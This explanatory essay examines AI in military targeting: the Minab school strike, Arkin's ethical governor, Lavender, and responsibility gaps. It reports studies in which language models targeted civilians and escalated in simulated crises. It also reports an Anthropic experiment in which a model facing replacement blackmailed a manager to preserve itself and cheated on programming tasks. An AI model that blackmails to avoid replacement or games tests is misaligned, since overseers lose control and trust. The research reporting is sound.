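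Of the 1,940 people it flags, 990 are civilians. A weapon that attacked everyone on the list would therefore kill more civilians than fighters, although the system is right about 99% of the civilians and 95% of the fighters. In general, if *b* is the share of fighters in the population, *d* the share of fighters detected and *f* the share of civilians wrongly flagged, then

share of flagged people who are fighters = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

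For 95% of the flagged people to be fighters, the system could wrongly flag only about 50 of the 99,000 civilians, or one in 2,000. On a front line where half of the people are fighters, about 99% of those the original system flagged would be fighters. This supports Arkin's view that ethical robots would be more useful in wars between states than in counterinsurgency.

The same calculation applies to people, and a frightened soldier may well mistake more than 1% of civilians for fighters. But he judges only those he meets, whereas software can assess a whole population, as Israel's Lavender system reportedly did in Gaza, so even a low error rate can produce a very large number of mistakes.

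### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and failed to do everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission classed the strike as the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, so a mistaken killing can be a crime if the attackers were careless enough. The United States had not accepted responsibility by September, though Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told Congress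 in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike.

The clearest findings concern the target data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. American records still described the site as military. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis by Orenstein (2026), traced the error to outdated target coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder reported that an analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but that the strike's planners never saw the note because the military's systems were not connected.

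Cohen's sources said that the planners did have a more general warning, in the form of database alerts that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. According to the sources, senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" as they hurried to provide targets for the start of the war. The pressure on them came from a schedule rather than from danger or exhaustion.

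The role of AI is less clear. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story in the Oman Observer.

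Officials told the Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error behind the Minab school strike. Sources gave a similar account in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But by September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry had told Bloomberg that it identified heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as one of several failures, along with outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site and compressed timelines. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg report.

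Both accounts could be right. People could have left a wrong entry in a database, and AI could then have helped them act on it before anyone checked it. But that would not show that AI selected the school, or that planners without AI would have spared it. The inquiry might answer this, but in October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

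In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) groups Minab with the strikes on Kunduz and Kabul as preventable tragedies and, as her title suggests, holds the Pentagon responsible. The most important point for Arkin's argument is that calmness would not have changed the record. A tireless and fearless weapon that relied on the same record would have hit the same school, unless it could recognise a playground on arrival and had a rule requiring it to stop.

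### Faults that people mostly do not share

An outdated record can mislead a person as easily as a machine. Other faults are more typical of software.

Image-recognition systems learn from examples and can fail badly when conditions differ from those examples. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Machines can therefore also perform worse under some conditions, which may differ from those that impair people. The data do not show how Maven would compare with a frightened gunner in bad weather, because the analysts were presumably not under fire and the software has probably improved since then.

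Enemies will also try to cause errors. In the same article, a man named Matviyuk said of the war in Ukraine that automatic targeting found fewer than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes another case in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers trained a system to detect people by having US Marines walk around in front of it, then asked eight of the Marines to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted across the field, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system missed all eight, though a human sentry would have noticed the moving box.

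Failing to detect a Marine harms no civilians, but the same weakness can also lead a system to attack the wrong target. An army could place a decoy missile launcher beside a hospital. It could also learn which features a system associates with civilians and copy them, forcing the other side to loosen its rules or lose battles. People can be fooled too, but one person may see through a trick that fools another, whereas identical machines tend to make the same mistake.

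Weapons that run the same software can all make the same error. Suppose 100 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of mistaking a van with a ladder on its roof for a rocket launcher. On average, one will make the mistake, and the chance that all of them do is practically zero. Now suppose 100 weapons run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that it has a fault that causes this mistake. The average is still one mistake, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 100. Those 100 attacks might all happen within an hour, before anyone had investigated one.

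Soldiers' errors are not fully independent either, since a bad briefing can mislead a whole company, as it did at My Lai. And when engineers find a fault in shared software, they can correct it in every weapon at once. How identical software compares with a varied group of soldiers therefore depends largely on how quickly someone notices the fault.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's ethical governor is meant to stop an unlawful shot whatever led the machine to propose it. It takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. In a design that he published with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in 2009, it is a separate module between the software that proposes an action and the weapon that carries it out. It works roughly like this:

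1. The robot's control software proposes to fire at a target and passes on what its sensors and databases contain about the target and its surroundings.
2. The governor converts this information into statements that it can test against rules, for example that the target is an enemy vehicle or that it is inside a cemetery.
3. It compares the statements with two kinds of coded rule. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations come from the mission, such as an order to attack enemy vehicles in a certain area.
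4. It blocks the shot if the shot would break even one prohibition. It also blocks the shot if no obligation calls for it, so the machine does not fire by default.
5. If the shot passes, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and civilian buildings for each available weapon, aiming point and firing position. It looks for a combination that would destroy the target with acceptable harm, given the target's military importance.
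6. It permits fire only if it finds such a combination.

One simulation was based on a 2006 incident in which American forces did not fire on a large gathering of Taliban fighters at a cemetery. In the simulation, a drone found the gathering, and the governor blocked the attack because a rule protected cemeteries. This shows the logic works when the software has the right facts, but a simulation can supply those facts directly.

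In a real village, the robot would have to perceive the facts its rules depend on. To apply the rule against attacking civilians, it must distinguish a farmer with a rifle from a fighter with one. To protect the wounded and those who surrender, it must recognise when a man on the ground can no longer fight, or when he is raising his hands to surrender rather than to throw something. To estimate the harm, it must know roughly how many people are behind walls it may be unable to see through. A person must also supply a value for the target's military importance. If any of these inputs is wrong, the governor can follow every rule and still permit an unlawful killing.

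The earlier cases show how much a governor's decisions depend on its inputs. At Kunduz, a governor that blocked firing unless a list of protected sites was loaded would have kept the gunship from shooting. In Kuwait, it would have received the classification "anti-radiation missile" and allowed the battery to fire in self-defense. At Minab, the target list would have identified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the governor would have had no record of children to count.

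### Holding fire and fixing faults

Supporters of autonomous weapons can accept all this and still argue that a machine should make fewer fatal errors, because it can wait without risking a soldier's life. Suppose engineers required stronger evidence before the system flagged anyone in the town of 100,000, and it then detected only 60% of the fighters but wrongly flagged only 50 civilians. The list would contain 600 fighters and 50 civilians, so 92% of the people on it would be fighters, instead of 49%. An army risking only equipment could accept leaving the other 400 fighters alone.

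Whether machines would make fewer targeting errors depends on how well their confidence scores indicate when they are likely to be wrong. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google tested image classifiers on pictures increasingly unlike their training data. The classifiers became less accurate, and their confidence scores became a worse guide to whether they were right. A weapon's targeting system might therefore be most overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, where caution matters most.

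The answer also depends on whether commanders want the machine to wait. Before Minab, the databases contained warnings about old intelligence, and senior officers bypassed them. Engineers could write a rule that forbids attacks based on records above a certain age, and software would apply it even on the busiest night of the war. But commanders in a hurry could also have the rule switched off.

Supporters also argue that people can test and correct machines far more thoroughly than they can soldiers. An army can run the same software through a million simulated checkpoints and replay a failure as often as it likes. Once engineers have corrected a fault, it will not return under pressure, whereas every new class of recruits has to learn the same lessons from the beginning.

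Rare errors are hard to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that a system makes fewer than one fatal error in 10,000 decisions, testers need about 30,000 decisions in a row without a fatal error, because 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. Testers can run that many in simulation, but the result holds only if the simulated decisions resemble those in the next war. Long service may not expose rare errors either, as the Patriot had been in use for almost 20 years when it shot down the Tornado.

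Correcting errors also requires someone to investigate them and share the findings. Analysts would normally have reviewed all the intelligence about the strike after Minab, but Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this review by early July. They also said Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. By September the command had tightened its targeting procedures and begun to use AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder reported that some targeting experts hope software will automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person. Such a check might have saved the school, and it does not require a weapon that chooses its own targets.

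### Putting AI models in command

Researchers have begun to test how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make military decisions. The models receive written descriptions instead of camera images, so the tests measure judgement rather than the ability to recognise images.

In *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), John Mavi and colleagues asked eight models outright to help break the law of war. Most of the models usually refused, though they varied in how clearly they explained why. Such open requests are the easy case, however. A commander who wants to hit a power station that also supplies a hospital will describe the station as a military target rather than ask for help breaking the law.

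In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall had three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) direct forces in 90 simulated crises, each lasting several turns. All three sometimes targeted civilian objects without being told to attack civilians. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. Drinkall's measure of the civilian casualties the models tolerated also rose as the crises went on, from an average of 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

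The models' tolerance for civilian deaths rose by two thirds during a crisis. Exhaustion or anger might well explain such a rise in a human staff, but the models could not have been exhausted, so something else in the worsening conflict must have changed their choices. They may have imitated how people in their training data escalate, or responded to more serious threats. The experiment did not put officers through the same crises, which is the comparison Arkin's standard requires, so it does not show that officers would have done better.

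Time pressure can also change what a model does. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of them. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but it escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. The models were making strategic decisions rather than choosing individual targets, and they may act differently in a game than they would in a real war. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a machine will behave the same way under pressure as without it.

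AI companies have since replaced the models in these tests, and the newer ones may do better. The large differences between the three models Drinkall tested suggest that AI systems, like soldiers, vary in how much restraint they show.

### Do machines really have nothing like stress?

Arkin assumes that a machine has no fear or anger. That seems safe for a missile's guidance system, but recent research has complicated the question for language models.

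Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard human anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. The model scored about 31 at first, 68 after being given accounts of traumatic events, including combat, and 44 after relaxation exercises. These changes may reflect little more than the model's tendency to continue in the tone of the text it was given. The study did not measure the quality of the model's decisions.

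Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and recorded which patterns of the model's internal activity accompanied each emotion (*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, 2026). They then strengthened or weakened some of these patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

Changing the strength of the model's emotion patterns changed its behavior. In one test, the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned a compromising secret about the manager responsible. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made an early version of the model more likely to blackmail him, and strengthening the pattern for calm made it less likely. A moderate increase in the pattern for anger also led to more blackmail, but a large one led the model to reveal the secret to the whole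 company, which left it with nothing to threaten him with. In another test, the model was given programming tasks that it could not pass honestly. The desperation pattern grew stronger as its attempts failed, and strengthening the pattern artificially made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning still sounded composed.

An internal state resembling desperation made the model more likely to behave harmfully, though the researchers did not claim that the model feels anything. The experiment has clear limits as evidence about war, because the researchers produced the largest effects by altering the model's internal activity directly, and they tested blackmail and cheating rather than decisions about targets. Engineers can also measure such patterns and perhaps keep them in check, which a sergeant cannot do with a soldier's anger.

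Most weapons do not run on language models. The Harpy compares radar signals with a stored list, the Patriot applies criteria for speed and flight path, and drones that steer themselves towards a target mostly use much smaller image-recognition networks. Nothing in these designs resembles the patterns that Anthropic found. Language models are more likely to be used earlier in the targeting process, helping people sort intelligence and suggest what deserves attention, as Claude did with Maven.

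Arkin himself did not want robots to be entirely without emotion. He and Ulam designed a companion to the governor, the "ethical adaptor", which includes a variable called guilt. This variable increases when an attack does more harm than the robot estimated. As it increases, the robot loses access to its more destructive weapons, and at the maximum the robot cannot fire at all. The robot cannot lower the value during the mission. The variable depends on an accurate count of the harm after each attack, so if the robot recorded dead civilians as fighters, those deaths would not increase the variable or restrict the robot's weapons.

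## Does sharing the decision with a machine weaken responsibility?

Arkin's guilt variable imitates a feeling that sometimes stops people from killing. An officer asked to approve an air strike may hold back because he would feel responsible for any deaths. That feeling is different from legal or moral responsibility, which he can bear without feeling guilty. It is also different from his chance of being caught, which depends on witnesses, records and investigators.

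Feeling responsible can restrain someone when nobody is watching. Legal responsibility works less directly, by establishing in advance which decisions people are responsible for and giving courts grounds to punish them. The likelihood of being caught can deter even a person who feels no guilt. Software that shares a decision might weaken an officer's feeling of responsibility but also make him easier to catch, for example by recording exactly what he approved.

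### Giving and taking orders

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar studies the feeling of responsibility by having volunteers give each other real electric shocks, unlike Milgram's fake ones. In *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard had 36 women take turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key that gave the victim a painful shock and earned the agent five euro cents, or a key that did neither. In one set of 60 trials the agent chose freely, and in another the commander told her which key to press.

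In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) had 48 people give orders to either another person or a simple robot that pressed the button. In a further condition, they only passed on the experimenter's orders. Participants in both studies later rated how responsible they had felt.

| Role | Average responsibility felt |
|---|---|
| Chose freely and pressed the key (2018) | 89% |
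| Ordered another person to press it (2018) | 82% |
| Pressed the key under orders (2018) | 41% |
| Ordered a robot to press the button (2022) | 86% |
| Ordered another person to press it (2022) | 76% |
| Passed on somebody else's order (2022) | 56% |

Following orders cut the feeling of responsibility by more than half. The effect size (*d*) was 1.37 standard deviations, and psychologists consider 0.8 large.

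People felt more responsible when they commanded a robot than when they commanded a person (*d* = 0.47), perhaps because they could not share the blame with a machine. Putting a machine in the chain of command therefore does not always weaken the feeling of responsibility. But the stronger feeling made no visible difference to what people did. They ordered an average of 22.6 shocks out of 60 through the robot and 22.5 through the person, which is a reason for caution about studies that measure only feelings. The robot did exactly what it was told, whereas an autonomous weapon would pick the target, so its commander could more easily think of the choice as the machine's.

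People may exaggerate how responsible they feel on a questionnaire to look decent, so the researchers also used an indirect measure. People tend to judge the time between an action and its result as shorter when they acted voluntarily. In the 2018 experiment, agents who chose freely estimated the time between the keypress and a tone at 437 milliseconds on average, and agents under orders estimated it at 487 (*d* = 0.73). Commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they were giving the orders (477) or merely watching (475). By this measure, when one woman ordered a shock and another delivered it, neither felt she had caused it. However, the commanders said they felt very responsible, so the two measures give different results, and it is unclear which better predicts behavior.

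Soldiers spend years following orders, which might change how they experience their own actions. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared 38 junior officer cadets with 39 civilian students. Orders lengthened the civilians' time estimates (*d* = 0.61) but not the cadets', which were fairly long even when the cadets chose freely. In a second experiment, 30 senior cadets responded to orders much as the civilians had (*d* = 0.60), whereas 27 privates and another 28 junior cadets showed no clear difference between free choice and orders.

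The researchers suggested that life in a strict hierarchy weakens the sense of agency and that officer training may restore it. They tested different people at each stage of a military career, so the groups may have differed from the start. But junior cadets who later left the military had shown a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed, the opposite of what we would expect if the army simply kept the people who felt most responsible.

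If the researchers are right, critics who fear that machines will remove soldiers' sense of responsibility may overestimate how responsible soldiers feel now, at least among privates. Refusing an order may not feel like a soldier's own act either. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed, even when they disobeyed to spare somebody. All these experiments used mild shocks between consenting volunteers, so they show how orders change a feeling but not how much that feeling restrains anyone in a war.

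### Letting the machine do it

When people can choose to act through software, some use it to do things they would rather not do themselves. In an experiment described in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people shared money with a recipient and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and people who held the AI more responsible were more likely to use it. People with a generous disposition used it more than selfish people did, apparently because it spared them the discomfort of being stingy.

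Delegation also seems to encourage cheating. In 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that participants cheated significantly more when they could hand the task to an AI, according to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*. They cheated most readily when they could give the AI a goal without telling it how to reach it. In the institute's *Tempted to cheat?*, the researcher Nils Köbis argues that designers should make it harder for users to hide behind the machine.

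Cheating for a little money is very different from killing, but a commander could give an autonomous weapon an equally vague goal. He could tell it to clear a district by morning and never have to tell anyone to shoot a civilian. Human subordinates receive vague orders too, and Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard found that hints from superiors led to more crimes than explicit orders did. A subordinate can ask what an order means, and engineers could program a weapon to request clarification.

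*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) tested officer cadets, who played drone operators and had to weigh an attack on enemies against the risk to others nearby. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI or with a cautious one. The AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. A cautious system might therefore restrain an aggressive officer, even if he feels less responsible. Earlier research cited in *Robots in the moral loop* found that people sometimes trust an AI's moral recommendations as much as human advice.

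### Following bad advice

An operator who feels less responsible for a decision may also check it less carefully. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, relied on AI in a security task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. A human analyst or an algorithm then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

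People with more background in AI tended to trust it more, but they did not always rely on it more. After hearing from the algorithm, those with the least knowledge and experience changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners knowing enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

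The differences are modest, and few people were at the expert end of the scale. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The figures also include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on AI rather than automation bias itself.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) came closer to measuring automation bias. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the algorithm was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3% of the time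 and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for other differences.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% right in practice rounds while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but they had surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people were more used to AI.

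People probably rely on AI less when they can see the answer for themselves. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which participants trusted AI advice too much. They sorted ambiguous images into enemies and civilians, received advice that was secretly random, and then decided whether to fire a missile. By contrast, in Australian experiments described in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, AI did not seem to affect decisions to shoot in simple situations where people were confident in what they saw.

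An officer who approves names from a database has a harder task because he cannot see whether a man is a fighter. He may also be tired, and none of these experiments tested fatigue. Ignoring the machine can also be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew overrode correct information from their computers.

### Twenty seconds per name

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects to be killed. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) described little human oversight and a permissive policy on casualties. Fortune (2024) pointed out that most warnings about AI in war had concerned robots that act alone. Lavender was AI decision support, because people still authorised each bombing.

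According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to check thoroughly why the system had chosen somebody or examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm he was male.

Democracy Now! reported that Lavender listed as many as 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* quotes a passage saying that the army knew the system made errors. On a list of that length, each percentage point of error means 370 people wrongly listed as targets. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of those errors, because it does not distinguish fighters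 from other men.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. In their view, the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before an attack under Israel's rules of engagement. Abraham's account relies heavily on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot inspect the approvals.

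The two accounts disagree about how carefully officers checked, but in both, commanders made the most important choices. The software marked people as suspected militants, and commanders decided how certain the identification had to be, what officers had to check and how many civilian deaths to accept. According to Democracy Now!, a second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked these suspects so that the army could attack them at home at night with their families. People, rather than the software, had decided that a man's return home was a good time to bomb him.

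Automation bias may therefore be the wrong explanation for what happened. If commanders had told an officer that he need not check a target, he was following their policy. Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish an operator's bias from procedures that have operators trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training officers to be sceptical could reduce the bias but would do little to change such a policy.

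The deaths also differ in whether they were mistakes. If Lavender wrongly marked a man as a fighter and the army killed him believing he was one, it killed him by mistake. His children's deaths were not mistaken in the same way if the officers expected the bomb to kill them, though that alone would not make the attack unlawful. Better software could prevent some wrong identifications, but it would not lower the number of deaths commanders were willing to accept.

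Lavender may still have made a large difference, because human analysts could hardly have produced so many names so quickly. Truthdig describes Lavender's purpose as removing the "human bottleneck" in assessing intelligence. That bottleneck limited how many people the army could attack, even if the analysts did not intend it as a safeguard. Many Israelis, presumably including some of the officers, were angry and afraid after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, but none of this required them to be.

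### The responsibility gap

With Lavender, a person approved each strike, and a court could in principle ask that person why. Some philosophers argue that with more autonomous machines there might be nobody to ask. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by learning machines. He reasoned that people are normally to blame only for what they can control, and that nobody fully controls a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns.

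Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) describes his example of an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombing enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow argues that its programmers are not to blame, because they could not predict what it would learn to do. Nor is its commander, who did not order the attack and could not have controlled it. The machine cannot be responsible either, because it cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Since a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, he concludes that armies must not use such weapons.

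Many philosophers reply that commanders and weapon makers remain responsible. Sven Nyholm compares the commander to a supervisor, who can be responsible for what others do under his authority. A commander who uses a weapon he knows is unpredictable has made a choice, and so has a company that hides a known fault. Sparrow could answer that this makes them guilty of recklessness or negligence, which are lesser wrongs than deliberately killing prisoners. Other philosophers, including Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, accept that there may be a gap in responsibility but think the weapons' benefits could outweigh it.

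The dispute matters less for atrocities that commanders want. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon to kill villagers is as guilty as if he had used a rifle, even if he did not control the details. The gap in responsibility is most serious when a machine does something terrible that nobody intended. But people already often escape serious punishment for unintended killings. The US military disciplined 16 people over the hospital attack in Kunduz but charged none of them with a crime, and it punished nobody for the Kabul drone strike. To compare machines with soldiers fairly, we would need to know whether machines would leave more deaths unpunished than soldiers already do.

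### Whom people blame

In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin asked people in 2007 who would be responsible for a lethal error. The table shows how many thought each party would bear significant or very significant responsibility.

| | Error by a soldier | Error by a robot under a soldier's control | Error by an autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soldier | 86% | 89% | Not asked |
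| Senior military authorities | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Politicians | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| The robot's designer | Not asked | 40% | 71% |
| The robot itself | Not asked | 18% | 41% |

With no soldier to blame, respondents put more responsibility on everyone else. They blamed no single party for the autonomous robot's error as much as they blamed the soldier in the other two cases, but most still held senior officers, designers and politicians responsible. If those people expected to be blamed, they might test the weapons more carefully or try harder to hide errors.

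Moshkina and Arkin based these figures on 430 volunteers who answered an online survey after seeing it in places such as robotics newsletters and magazine articles. More than half had experience in robotics research, so the results do not represent public opinion. The respondents were also imagining machines that hardly anyone had seen in use.

Kneer and Christen tested similar questions in an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read a version of Sparrow's example, in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was human for some participants and an AI for others. Participants considered the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, with effect sizes between 0.58 and 0.73 in the three countries. But they considered him less responsible than a human pilot who had dropped the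 bomb himself.

The participants also blamed the AI pilot, though less than the human one. In the United States and Germany, they rated its responsibility clearly above the middle of the scale. This worries Kneer and Christen because commanders or manufacturers could exploit it by encouraging the public to blame the machine. Pfaff feared that commanders would learn to do this, and these results suggest that the public would be receptive. The participants judged an imagined case, however, so their answers do not show how a court would decide a real one.

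### Who keeps the records?

Machines could also make it easier to catch people who commit atrocities. In a 2006 survey, many American soldiers and Marines did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Even if no one reported an attack, a weapon could record what its sensors detected, how it classified the target, who approved the attack and how long that person took to decide.

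Recordings have exposed crimes that soldiers kept quiet about. In 2011 a British marine, Sergeant Alexander Blackman, shot and killed a wounded Afghan insurgent. The other marines on the patrol did not report him, but one of their helmet cameras had filmed the killing, and police later found the video on a marine's laptop during an unrelated investigation. A court martial convicted Blackman of murder. The video could prove what he did but not how far he was to blame. In 2017 an appeal court reduced the conviction to manslaughter after accepting psychiatrists' evidence that he had been suffering from a mental disorder related to the stress of his deployment.

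Police found that video by luck, and an army that holds a recording can also keep it secret. In July 2007, American helicopter crews in Baghdad killed about a dozen people, including two employees of the news agency Reuters, and the helicopters' cameras filmed the attack. Reuters asked for the video under freedom of information law and did not get it. The public saw it only in 2010, after the soldier Chelsea Manning gave it to WikiLeaks.

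The effect of machine records depends on who controls them. Suppose four soldiers see a murder and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If a machine replaces the soldiers and records every murder, but the commander who holds the recordings passes on only one in ten, the chance of exposure falls to 10%. If the recordings instead went straight to an independent prosecutor who pursued half of them, the chance would be 50%.

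A government could arrange this by sending a copy of every record to military prosecutors or a parliamentary committee, in a form that commanders could not alter. It would have little reason to do this if the killings were its own policy. Outside investigators would then need leaks, intercepted data or evidence from the ground, much as they do now. Even an honest government might refuse to publish records from which an enemy could learn how its weapons select targets.

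Records could probably settle part of the dispute about Lavender. If the system logged when each officer opened a file and when he approved the target, the logs would show whether 20 seconds was typical. The Israeli military would hold those logs and decide whether anyone else could read them.
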